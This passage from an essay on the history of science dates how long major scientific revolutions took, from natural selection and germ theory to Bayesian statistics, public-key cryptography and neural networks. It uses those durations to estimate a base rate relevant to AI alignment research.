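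William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, added to the difficulty in 1866 when he calculated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was about a hundred million years old, which seemed far too short a time for natural selection. His figure was much too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Biologists who took it seriously were reasonable, like the astronomers who doubted Copernicus because the stars looked too big.

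So biologists who believed in evolution looked for other causes. Lamarckians thought that animals pass on traits they acquire through effort or use, which would let a whole population change together and avoid the swamping problem. Supporters of orthogenesis thought that species follow built-in trends, even harmful ones, and cited the Irish elk's enormous antlers. Others held that new species appear in sudden jumps, or that God supplied the useful variations. Many scientists combined several of these ideas with natural selection, as Darwin did in his later editions. For this reason *Eclipsing the Eclipse?* objects to the usual story of an "eclipse of Darwinism", which it says has limited who counts as a Darwinian. The objection to the label is fair, but biologists who thought selection was the main cause of evolution do seem to have been a minority.

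The missing theory of inheritance arrived in 1900, when botanists took up Gregor Mendel's work on peas, but at first it made natural selection look even weaker. The traits Mendel studied came in distinct forms, such as round and wrinkled seeds. William Bateson in Cambridge and Hugo de Vries in Amsterdam concluded that evolution also happens in sharp steps, and that selection among small differences can't produce a new species. Karl Pearson and Raphael Weldon, who measured small differences in large populations, defended gradual change and fought bitterly with Bateson's side. In 1902 Pearson's former student Udny Yule tried to reconcile the two views, with little success.

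In 1918 Ronald Fisher showed that if many separate hereditary factors each have a small effect on a trait such as height, together they produce the smooth range of variation that Pearson had measured. Inherited factors can therefore be discrete even when the trait looks continuous. Discrete factors also solve the swamping problem. G. H. Hardy had shown in 1908 that random mating alone doesn't change the proportions of a factor's different forms, so variation persists until selection or something else removes it. Fisher set out the full theory in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), and over the next fifteen years or so he, Sewall Wright, J. B. S. Haldane, Julian Huxley and others persuaded most biologists to accept it.

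Whether natural selection was usable in 1859 is debatable. Weldon tested it in the 1890s by measuring shore crabs at Plymouth and Naples, and he thought he could see selection gradually changing them. But nobody could work out what selection would do over many generations without knowing how inheritance works, so 1930 seems a better date for when it became usable. If we use that date, the second stage lasted over ninety years and the third about fifteen.

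### Was Mendel ignored?

Mendel, a friar who taught science in Brno, experimented on peas from 1856 to 1863 and published his results in 1866. He crossed plants that bred true for contrasting traits. If one parent had round seeds and the other wrinkled ones, all the hybrids had round seeds, but about a quarter of the next generation had wrinkled seeds again. In modern notation, each hybrid is Aa, with one factor for round seeds (A) and one for wrinkled seeds (a), and passes on either with equal chance. Crossing two hybrids then gives AA, Aa and aa in the ratio 1:2:1. Since A hides a, three plants in four have round seeds.

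Almost nobody used Mendel's result for thirty-four years. In 1900 de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported similar findings and credited Mendel, and by 1906 the new science of genetics dominated research on heredity internationally. The usual explanation for the delay is that Mendel was ahead of his time. In 1979 the historian Robert Olby suggested instead that Mendel was contributing to a long-running argument among botanists about whether crossing two species could produce a new one, and that he cared about inheritance only where it bore on that argument. Mendel's introduction gives this some support. He says his objective was to follow how hybrids develop in their progeny, and he lists earlier hybridisers as his predecessors (Abbott and Fairbanks's translation, *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*, 2016).

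Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, disagree with Olby. They found two newspaper articles from 1861 about Mendel's attempts to breed better vegetables and flowers. They also point to his abbot, Cyrill Napp, who told a meeting of sheep breeders in 1837 that the real question was what is inherited and how. Mendel's paper uses the word "inheritance" only once, but they think it is unmistakably about the rules of inheritance.

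The best evidence on why Mendel's paper had so little effect comes from Carl Nägeli, a professor in Munich and the only eminent botanist known to have discussed it with him. Nägeli understood that Mendel was writing about inherited characters, but he didn't believe that the factors could stay separate. In his notes he predicted that the apparently pure offspring of a hybrid would eventually vary again, because a plant bred from an Aa hybrid must still contain some a. He could have tested this prediction in a garden over a few summers.

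Mendel's readers also knew of no physical process that could explain his ratios. Biologists worked out how chromosomes behave in cell division and fertilisation mostly in the 1880s, and only then could they picture something in the cell that comes in pairs and separates. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, argues that Mendel combined physics, statistics, botany and local breeding lore as nobody else did, so he looks advanced or old-fashioned depending on which of these we compare him with. Even his rediscoverers disagreed about how many laws he had found. De Vries credited him with two, and Correns replied that there was only one.

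Mendel was probably both neglected and working on a question that few others shared. The thirty-four years were not spent persuading sceptics, since very few people had engaged with his paper. Fairbanks (2019), in *Mendel and Darwin*, finds that Mendel read and annotated Darwin's books while Darwin knew nothing of Mendel. Reading Mendel's paper probably would not have saved Darwin much time, because when biologists did read it, many of them spent the next two decades using it to argue against natural selection.

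### Germs

In the early nineteenth century, most doctors blamed epidemics on bad air and the patient's constitution, and thought one disease could have many causes. Jakob Henle argued in 1840 that living organisms cause contagious diseases. According to The Victorian Web, he also set out three of the four principles for proving this that Robert Koch later made famous.

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis worked in a Vienna maternity clinic where roughly 10 percent of mothers died of childbed fever. The rate was less than half that in a neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives. The medical students in his clinic attended mothers after dissecting corpses, so he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The following year, about 1 percent of the mothers died.

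*Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory* (Carter, 1985) shows that doctors rejected Semmelweis's claim, made from 1850, that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever. Nearly everyone agreed that decaying matter on the hands could cause some cases and that chlorine helped to prevent them, contrary to the popular story that doctors rejected hand-washing out of pride. Carl Braun, Semmelweis's successor at the clinic, listed thirty possible causes, including chills, mistakes in diet and conception itself. Braun had a point by the standards of the time, because doctors defined childbed fever by its symptoms, and several different disorders can produce the same symptoms. Semmelweis's claim made sense only if doctors defined the disease by its cause, and this new definition was the real conceptual change. His washing experiment was cheap and its result was dramatic,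 but it could not show that all the cases had a single cause.

Braun was closer than Semmelweis to the germ theory in one respect, because he took seriously the idea that microscopic parasites reached patients through the air, which Semmelweis dismissed. In 1862 Braun encouraged a young assistant, Carl Mayrhofer, to look for them. Mayrhofer saw nothing until Braun got him a better microscope. He then found microbes in the discharges of more than a hundred patients and victims, grew them in a sugar solution, filtered them out and injected them into rabbits, which died with similar damage. Koch's proof for other diseases, about fifteen years later, had the same outline. National Geographic's *'Wash your hands' was once controversial medical advice* (2020) says that Semmelweis's work led to Louis Pasteur's germ theory. But Carter finds little evidence that later researchers consciously adopted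 Semmelweis's method, and suspects that any influence passed through Mayrhofer.

Pasteur had meanwhile shown that living microbes cause fermentation, and in 1867 the surgeon Joseph Lister used this to justify killing germs in wounds with carbolic acid. Koch worked out the life cycle of the anthrax bacterium in 1876 and soon improved the methods for staining microbes and growing them on solid surfaces, where each colony comes from a single kind. In 1882 he announced the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Other laboratories could copy his procedure, and discoveries followed quickly. Popular Science's *From the archives* lists the discovery of the microbes that cause cholera (1883), diphtheria (1884), pneumonia (1886), meningitis (1887) and tetanus (1889). Pasteur had also held a public demonstration in 1881, in which his vaccinated sheep survived a dose of anthrax that killed all the unvaccinated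 ones.

About 1890 is a fair date for working consensus, though a review of James F. Stark's *The Making of Modern Anthrax, 1875–1920* describes the change as slow, never complete at any one point and different from place to place. The second stage, from Henle to Koch's work on anthrax, took thirty-six years. Henle knew roughly what a proof would look like at the start, so most of the delay was probably a wait for microscopes, stains and culture methods.

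### DNA

By 1940 geneticists knew that genes sit on chromosomes, which contain protein and DNA. Most assumed that genes were made of protein, because proteins are built from about twenty different units and vary enormously. DNA has only four units, called bases, and chemists thought these repeated in a fixed order, which would mean DNA could not carry hereditary information.

In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published evidence against this view. Extracts from a deadly strain of pneumonia bacteria could permanently turn a harmless strain into the deadly one. They purified the active substance and found that enzymes that digest protein did not affect it, while enzymes that break down DNA destroyed it. Critics replied that a trace of protein might have survived the purification. Many geneticists were also unsure whether bacteria had genes like those of other organisms.

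Both objections soon weakened. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four bases differ between species, so DNA was not a simple repeating pattern. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the protein of a virus with radioactive sulphur and its DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let it infect bacteria, and shook off the empty virus coats in a kitchen blender. Most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria, while most of the sulphur had stayed outside. Biologists found this experiment more convincing than Avery's, although it left far more stray protein in the sample. The most likely reason is that Chargaff's work had made the conclusion believable by then.

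James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, relying heavily on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins. Each base on one strand pairs with one particular base on the other, so either strand can serve as a template for copying the whole molecule. Researchers could now treat a gene as a sequence of chemical letters and ask how cells translate that sequence into protein. Four letters form only 16 two-letter words, too few for the 20 amino acids in proteins, but they form 64 three-letter words. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put an artificial RNA made of one repeated letter into a cell extract and got a protein chain made of one repeated amino acid. Other laboratories took up the method at once, and by 1966 they had deciphered essentially the whole code.

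Most biologists studying genes were probably thinking in terms of DNA sequences by about 1960, sixteen years after Avery's paper.

### Stomach ulcers

In the 1970s doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid, which they thought stress and diet made worse. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Most specialists believed that bacteria could not live in so much acid and attributed such sightings to contamination. Warren and a younger colleague, Barry Marshall, tried for months to grow the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They succeeded in 1982, after leaving a culture in the incubator over the Easter holiday, longer than the usual two days. In their study of a hundred patients, published in 1984, all thirteen with ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach, had the bacterium.

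This did not prove that the bacteria caused the ulcers, since they might just thrive in damaged tissue. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer. Many infected people never get ulcers, which also counted against his hypothesis. Doctors already had drugs that healed ulcers by reducing acid, though the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them.

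Doctors changed their minds because trials showed that antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning. In a trial Marshall's group published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 21 percent of the patients who had cleared the infection and 84 percent of those who had not. Other groups found much the same, and in February 1994 a consensus panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. The third stage had taken ten years. Each trial had to follow patients for a year or more, so even an open-minded profession would have needed several years.

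The change in how specialists understood ulcers barely counts as a conceptual revolution. They had to see ulcers as an infection rather than a problem of acid, but every concept they needed came from germ theory. The case is mainly useful for showing how long acceptance can take when the supporting theory is already a century old.

### What made acceptance fast or slow

Scientists accepted new ideas quickly when sceptics could easily repeat a decisive experiment. Laboratories across Europe copied Koch's methods within a few years, and biochemists copied Nirenberg's within months. Acceptance was slow when a theory depended on another that did not yet exist, as natural selection depended on a theory of inheritance.

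Differences in how easily ideas could be tested by experiment don't fully explain how long these revolutions took. Anyone with a vegetable patch could have repeated Mendel's crosses, but hardly anyone tried, and naturalists accepted common descent in about sixteen years without a decisive experiment. Missing theories explain the delays better. Semmelweis, Mendel and Avery all had strong results that their colleagues could not fit with anything else they knew, and in each case opinion moved after other people had supplied the missing theory.

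The table uses the same dating rule as the physics table, with the longest stage in bold. The consensus dates are again the least certain.

| Case | Problem recognised | Idea | Usable theory | Working consensus | Years in each stage | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | 1830s | 1837 | 1859 | about 1875 | up to 7, **22**, 16 | about 40 |
| Natural selection | 1830s | 1838 | 1930 (or 1859) | about 1945 | up to 8, **92**, 15 | about 110 |
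| Mendelian inheritance | 1860s | 1866 | 1866 | about 1906 | up to 6, 0, **40** | about 40 |
| Germ theory | about 1840 | 1840 | 1876 | about 1890 | 0, **36**, 14 | about 50 |
| DNA as the genetic material | 1944 | 1944 | 1953 | about 1960 | 0, **9**, 7 | about 16 |
| Bacteria as a cause of ulcers | 1979 | 1982 | 1984 | 1994 | 3, 2, **10** | about 15 |

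## How long did revolutions in statistics and computing take?

Much of the work in statistics and computing has consisted of turning informal notions, such as "cause", "secret" and "computable", into mathematics. No experiment can settle what these words ought to mean, whereas a botanist who doubted Mendel could have tested his claims by growing peas. Alignment seems closer to this work in statistics and computing than to geology or genetics, since there is no agreed mathematical definition of a machine that pursues what its users intend.

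Statisticians and computer scientists rarely face an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, so the durations in this section start when researchers recognised that they lacked a definition or method they needed.

### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, described how a philosophical problem can become a mathematical one and then an engineering one. His example was causation, where philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others worked out mathematically when data can reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that finds those causes in seconds. Muehlhauser thought each part of the alignment problem was at some stage of the same progression.

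Muehlhauser warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. He cited Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for predicting the next item in a sequence. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Some very able people thought it was a perfect theory of learning from experience, but he said it falls short for subtle reasons. He thought a mistake like that could be fatal if built into a self-improving AI.

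In *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?*, Gelman and Vehtari (2020) choose eight ideas and say that each made a formal method out of something statisticians had considered "more a matter of taste or philosophy than statistics".

The pattern seems right, but Muehlhauser's example makes the mathematical step look quicker than it was. A reader commenting on *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* pointed out that the geneticist Sewall Wright had solved a simpler version of the problem, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Wright published his method in 1921, about seventy years before Pearl's breakthrough.

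### Causation

Informally, a cause makes a difference to its effect, while two things can be correlated without either affecting the other. Holland (1986) wrote in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that causal questions had "dogged at the heels of statistics since its earliest days". Formal work began around 1920, so that is a fair start date.

Wright drew an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave each arrow a number for its strength. If A affects B with strength a, and B affects C with strength b, the correlation between A and C should be ab. He could therefore estimate the strengths from measured correlations. Critics accused him of extracting causes from correlations, and he replied that he had combined the correlations with causal assumptions, which he had stated in the diagram.

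In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician working on crop trials, gave a different definition. Each plot of land has two possible yields, Y₁ with a treatment and Y₀ without it, and the effect of the treatment is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both. But if the experimenter chooses the treated plots at random, the treated and untreated plots will be alike on average, and the difference between their average yields is a good estimate of the average effect.

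Many important questions can't be studied with random assignment, because researchers can't order people to smoke, for example. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) confirms that Neyman's notation was in leading journals by the 1930s. But Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *A Brief History of the Potential Outcomes Approach to Causal Inference*, recount that for decades statisticians who used the notation for experiments didn't use it for other studies. Donald Rubin extended it to studies without random assignment in 1974.

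Neyman himself did not want to apply his approach outside experiments. Rubin, who had the office next to his at Berkeley in the mid-1970s, suggested over lunch that it would obviously work there too. By Rubin's account in Li and Mealli (2014), *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin*, Neyman answered that causality was "far too speculative in nonrandomized settings" and changed the subject to astronomy. He didn't mention that he had invented the notation, which Rubin learned only in 1990, when an English translation of Neyman's early work appeared. So at least part of the fifty-year gap came from a view about which questions a careful statistician should ask.

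Pearl, a computer scientist, returned to diagrams. In a book of 1988 he used networks of arrows to calculate probabilities, and over the next few years he and others gave the arrows an explicitly causal meaning. He wrote do(x) for setting a variable to x, as opposed to merely observing that it equals x. If z stands for all the common causes of x and y, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z.

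Suppose half of all patients with some disease have a severe form, and doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. Among mild cases, 90 percent recover with the drug and 80 percent without it. Among severe cases, 50 percent recover with it and 40 percent without it. Overall, 58 percent of treated patients recover, compared with 72 percent of untreated patients, so the drug looks harmful. The formula weights mild and severe cases equally, because each group is half of all patients, and gives recovery rates of 70 percent with the drug and 60 percent without it.

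Epidemiologists had long adjusted their figures in much this way. Pearl mainly added rules for deciding from a diagram which variables to adjust for and whether the data can answer the question. Referees disliked the work, but an editor overruled them and published it in 1995. Pearl's book *Causality* followed in 2000. In 2006, Pearl and Ilya Shpitser proved the rules complete, meaning that if the rules cannot extract an effect from the data, no method can without further assumptions.

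Philosophers contributed directly to the engineering. Carnegie Mellon University's *Theory of Causation* explains that you can't tell from a correlation between two variables which causes which, but with three or more variables you sometimes can. Suppose A and B are uncorrelated, but both are correlated with C. Then C is probably not a cause of either, because that would normally make A and B correlated too. Software can search large datasets for such patterns.

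Imbens and Rubin say it took a quarter of a century after 1974 for Neyman's notation to become widely accepted as a way to define causal effects, which would put working consensus at about 2000. Ordinary practice may have changed later. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, searched economics working papers for mentions of experiments and of the methods that economists use in place of them. By 2024 about 55 percent of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned them, against 38 percent in finance and just over 30 percent in macroeconomics and other fields. Those fields were then at about the level that applied microeconomics had reached in 2012 to 2014.

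Medical researchers took up Pearl's diagrams later and less thoroughly. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams and found that in 39 cases the researchers adjusted for a different set of variables than their own diagram called for. Some left variables out, mostly because data were missing, and others added variables that the diagram gave them no reason to include.

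### Bayesian methods

How far should new evidence change a belief? Thomas Bayes, an English minister, solved a special case in a paper published in 1763, after his death, and Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a fuller treatment in 1774. In modern notation,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand. Laplace often had no idea what the prior should be, and treated every possibility as equally likely.

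Critics thought this arbitrary, but Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, finds that statisticians kept using the method through the nineteenth century, largely because nobody offered a systematic alternative. In the 1920s and 1930s, Fisher and Neyman offered alternatives based on long-run frequencies, which avoid assigning a probability to a hypothesis. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, says their work eclipsed the older approach for about 25 years.

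The revival began around 1950. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published a proof that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency must act as if they held numerical probabilities. The prior was now a person's own opinion and no longer had to represent ignorance. Robert Schlaifer, a historian whom Harvard Business School had asked to teach statistics, reached a similar view independently. According to Fienberg, he read the standard authors, decided they did not help a businessman make decisions, and worked out his own theory. Fienberg considers the revival complete by 1962.

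Most statisticians still couldn't use the theory. To calculate P(E), they had to add up a term for every possible combination of the unknown quantities. Ten unknowns with a hundred possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. Rubin recalled that even in the late 1960s students inverted matrices by hand, because "nobody could compute anything difficult back then".

Physicists at Los Alamos had published a way around this in 1953. Their program moved at random among the possibilities. It always accepted a step to a more probable one, and accepted a step to a less probable one with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. In the long run, the program visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. P(E) cancels out because the program uses only ratios. One run of fewer than a hundred rounds took four or five hours.

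Mainstream statisticians adopted Markov chain Monte Carlo methods only after Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith demonstrated them in 1990. Robert and Casella (2008), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, attribute the delay partly to slow computers, and partly to statisticians' unfamiliarity with the mathematics and doubts about whether the method was practical. They say everything needed was available by the mid-1980s. Martin Tanner and Wing Wong had published nearly the same method in 1987, but under a name that made it look useful only for missing data. Tanner and Wong (2011), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, recall that some Bayesians also objected on principle to using random numbers. So better computers would probably have shortened the delay by decades, but confusion and distaste still held up adoption for a few years after those computers arrived.

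Free-standing software for Bayesian methods appeared in 1991, and the methods were an ordinary part of statistics by about 2000. Drug regulators were slower to adopt them. The US Food and Drug Administration published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* in January 2026, and it is still draft guidance.

The Bayesian revolution in statistics took roughly fifty years, from Savage's first doubts about the prevailing theory in 1951 to about 2000. Counting from Bayes would give well over two centuries, but for most of the first 150 years his approach had no serious rival, so there was nothing to overturn.

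### Significance testing

Fisher used the p-value to address the informal question of whether a result could be due to luck. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

But researchers usually want to know how likely the effect is to be real. Suppose they test a thousand hypotheses, of which a hundred are true, and their experiments detect half of the true ones. They will get 50 correct findings and about 45 false ones, which is 5 percent of the other 900. Nearly half of their significant results will be wrong, even though they ran every test correctly.

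Rozeboom (1960), in *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test*, illustrated a related objection with an imaginary graduate student. One theory predicts that a teaching method has no effect, and another predicts an effect of 10. The student measures 8.5, with a standard error of 5. That isn't far enough from zero to be significant, so by the custom of the time he reports support for the theory of no effect. The data fit the prediction of 10 far better, but he didn't test that prediction, so his conclusion depends on which theory he happened to treat as the default.

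Psychologists could have done better without a new theory or a faster computer by reporting confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible sizes for an effect and which Neyman had defined in the 1930s. But significance tests kept spreading for decades after the warnings. Raymond Hubbard's *Will the ASA's Efforts to Improve Statistical Practice be Successful?* (2019) reports that 56 percent of empirical articles in leading social science journals used them in the 1960s and 92 percent did in the 1990s. By 2017, researchers had cited 25 prominent critiques of the tests more than 32,000 times.

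The critics gained ground in the 2010s, when researchers began repeating large numbers of published studies. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments and got a significant result in only 36 percent of them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a broader attempt to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55 percent replicated, even though most of the repeat studies were large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size. Significance testing doesn't explain all the failures, because journals also preferred positive results and many of the original samples were small.

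Reform has been partial. One psychology journal banned p-values in 2015, and the American Statistical Association warned against common misuses in 2016. Some journals now agree to publish a study before its authors know the result. But most researchers still use the 0.05 rule, and its critics disagree about what should replace it. This revolution is unfinished after 66 years, almost all of them spent in the third stage.

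### Computability

People have followed mechanical procedures such as long division for thousands of years without needing to define what a mechanical procedure is. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether some procedure could determine if any given statement of basic formal logic is valid. Mathematicians could prove that the answer was yes by producing such a procedure, but to prove that it was no, they needed a definition that covered every possible procedure.

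Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a formal definition of what can be computed in 1936. Turing based his on a human clerk doing a calculation, who looks at a symbol on a square of paper, may replace it, moves to a neighbouring square and remembers a limited number of things. He defined an imaginary machine that does only this, and called a number computable if such a machine can write out its digits.

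He could then prove that some tasks are impossible. In the usual modern version of the argument, suppose a program could always tell whether any other program will eventually stop. We could use it to build a second program that applies this test to itself and does the opposite of the result, stopping if the result is "runs forever" and running forever if it is "stops". Either result would be wrong, so the first program can't exist. By a similar argument, Hilbert's procedure can't exist either. Turing's definition also allowed a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given its description, as a modern computer does with software.

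Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the day, had found Church's definition unconvincing but accepted Turing's. Turing had also proved that the two definitions cover the same procedures. Logicians seem to have agreed by about 1940, and the whole process took around twelve years.

### Information

Telegraph and telephone engineers wanted to know how much information a line could carry. Harry Nyquist studied the question in 1924, and in 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. His measure treats all messages as equally likely and largely leaves out noise, which was the engineers' main practical problem.

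In 1948 Claude Shannon, who like Nyquist and Hartley worked in the Bell telephone system, defined the information in a message by how unpredictable it is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible message. A fair coin toss carries one bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only 0.47 bits, because the receiver can usually guess it. Long records of such tosses can therefore shrink to less than half their length without losing anything.

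Shannon also proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate, called its capacity, and that below this rate a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. Engineers had generally assumed that they could reduce errors only by sending more and more slowly. The proof gave no method for building good practical codes, and nobody came close to the limit until 1993. But engineers adopted the concepts quickly, and by 1956 Shannon was complaining that people in other fields had taken them up because they were fashionable.

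Information theory took 24 years to develop, counting from Nyquist's work, and perhaps seven more years for a consensus to form around it. War work took up part of this time, but it also gave Shannon a closely related problem in cryptography.

### Hard problems and secret messages

By the 1960s programmers knew of puzzles that seemed to need a search through every possibility. In 1965 Jack Edmonds proposed calling a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem with n = 100 items, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

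In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that an efficient method for one problem in logic would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, a class now called NP. Leonid Levin independently found much the same result in the Soviet Union. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including ones about scheduling and packing, share this property, now called NP-completeness. Programmers could now show that a problem was as hard as hundreds of others that nobody had solved efficiently, and stop looking for an efficient exact method. Other researchers quickly extended Karp's list, so about 1975 is a fair date for consensus.

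Cryptographers soon found a use for hard problems. In 1949 Shannon had defined perfect secrecy, which means that an eavesdropper learns nothing from an intercepted message, however much computing power they have. This requires a shared secret key as long as the message. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman required only that breaking the code take an impractical amount of computing, and showed that two strangers could then agree on a secret key over a public channel.

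A toy version uses the public numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6 and sends Bob 8, the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23. Bob secretly picks 15 and sends back 19, the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23. Alice then divides 19⁶ by 23, Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but would need one of the secret numbers to compute the 2, and as far as anyone then knew, recovering one was impractical when the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

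Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced a full encryption system, RSA, in 1977. British government cryptographers had found the main ideas between 1970 and 1974 but kept them secret until 1997, so their work didn't speed up public research.

Nobody had yet defined what it meant for such a system to be secure. The gap became obvious around 1980, when Richard Lipton noticed that a scheme for playing poker by encrypted messages leaked partial information about the cards. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed that an encrypted message should not help an eavesdropper compute anything about its contents. Plain RSA fails this test because, if the message is either "yes" or "no", anyone can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches. Encryption therefore has to include some randomness to meet the definition.

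Even this definition was incomplete, much as Muehlhauser would have predicted. It covered attackers who only listen, but not those who also send altered messages and watch how the receiver responds. Theorists had defined security against this second kind of attack by about 1991. Many engineers ignored their definitions until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that he could decrypt a protected web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting which ones it rejected.

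### Neural networks

Neural networks fit the pattern least well. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts defined an artificial neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned its weights from examples by adjusting them after each mistake.

A single layer of such neurons can't learn some very simple rules, such as firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. To follow this rule, a neuron with threshold t would need each weight to be greater than t and the sum of the weights to be no greater than t. Also, t couldn't be negative, because the neuron must not fire when both inputs are off. No neuron can meet all these conditions. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in 1969, and many researchers lost interest.

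Networks with more layers avoid the problem, but researchers needed a way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974. Most machine learning researchers preferred other techniques until 2012, when a network trained on 1.2 million images won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. By about 2015 most of the field had switched.

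The winning network used a fairly modest development of the 1986 method, with vastly more data and computing power. Gelman and Vehtari say that many models with large numbers of parameters had limited use until there was enough computing power to run them. Sceptics in the 1990s could hardly have known that scale would make such a difference, since nobody was able to test it.

### Why some took under a decade

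Computability, NP-completeness and public-key cryptography all went from a recognised problem to a usable theory in under ten years. Readers could check the central arguments in a few days, without making observations or running experiments, and only a small number of mathematically trained people had to agree. By contrast, critics of significance testing had to change the habits of many thousands of researchers, whose careers depended on publishing significant results.

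The fast cases also built on existing theories. Turing used techniques from Gödel's 1931 work, Cook used Turing's machines, and Diffie and Hellman used the new theory of computationally hard problems. This fits the biological cases, in which acceptance often came only after a missing theory was developed.

Deciding whether to count the informal prehistory is harder. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined settling arguments by calculation, and if we count from him, computability took over 250 years. Starting there seems unreasonable, because hardly anyone worked on the problem in between and the mathematics they needed did not exist.

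But counting from 1928 understates how long the work took. Hilbert could ask his question only because logicians had a precise language for stating it, which Gottlob Frege had first published in 1879 and others had spent decades repairing. From Frege to Turing is 57 years, and much of that time went on the step from philosophy to mathematics that Muehlhauser thought people do badly. The eight years from 1928 to 1936 cover only the time it took to answer a well-stated question. A field that is still looking for its question should probably expect to take closer to 57 years.

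The table leaves out the informal prehistory but otherwise follows the earlier ones.

| Case | Problem recognised | Idea | Usable theory | Working consensus | Years in each stage | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | about 1920 | 1921–1923 | 1974 | 2000–2015 | up to 3, **about 50**, 26–41 | 80–95 |
| Bayesian revival | 1951 | 1954 | 1990 | about 2000 | 3, **36**, 10 | about 50 |
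| Critique of significance testing | 1960 | 1960 | 1960 | not reached | 0, 0, **66 so far** | over 66 |
| Computability | 1928 | 1936 | 1936 | about 1940 | **8**, 0, 4 | about 12 |
| Information theory | 1924 | 1948 | 1948 | about 1955 | **24**, 0, 7 | about 31 |
| NP-completeness | 1965 | 1971 | 1972 | about 1975 | **6**, 1, 3 | about 10 |
| Public-key cryptography | about 1972 | 1976 (1970 in secret) | 1977 | about 1980 | **4**, 1, 3 | about 8 |
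| Definitions of security | about 1980 | 1982 | 1982 | late 1990s | 2, 0, **about 16** | about 18 |
| Neural networks | 1943 | 1958 | 1986 | about 2015 | 15, 28, **29** | about 72 |

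## What do the cases add up to as a base rate?

The 21 revolutions dated so far, from continental drift to neural networks, took from 8 to about 240 years, with a median of 40. These figures give a first base rate, a measure of how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases.

The table lists the cases from fastest to slowest. General relativity appears once, with gravitation specialists as the field, though counting its wider use would also leave the median at 40 years. The last column counts from an earlier event in cases where that event could arguably be called the beginning.

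| Case | Problem to idea | Idea to usable theory | Usable theory to consensus | Total years | Years from earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| NP-completeness | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Computability | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 | over 250 |
| General relativity | up to 2 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 61 |
| Bacteria and ulcers | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| DNA | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
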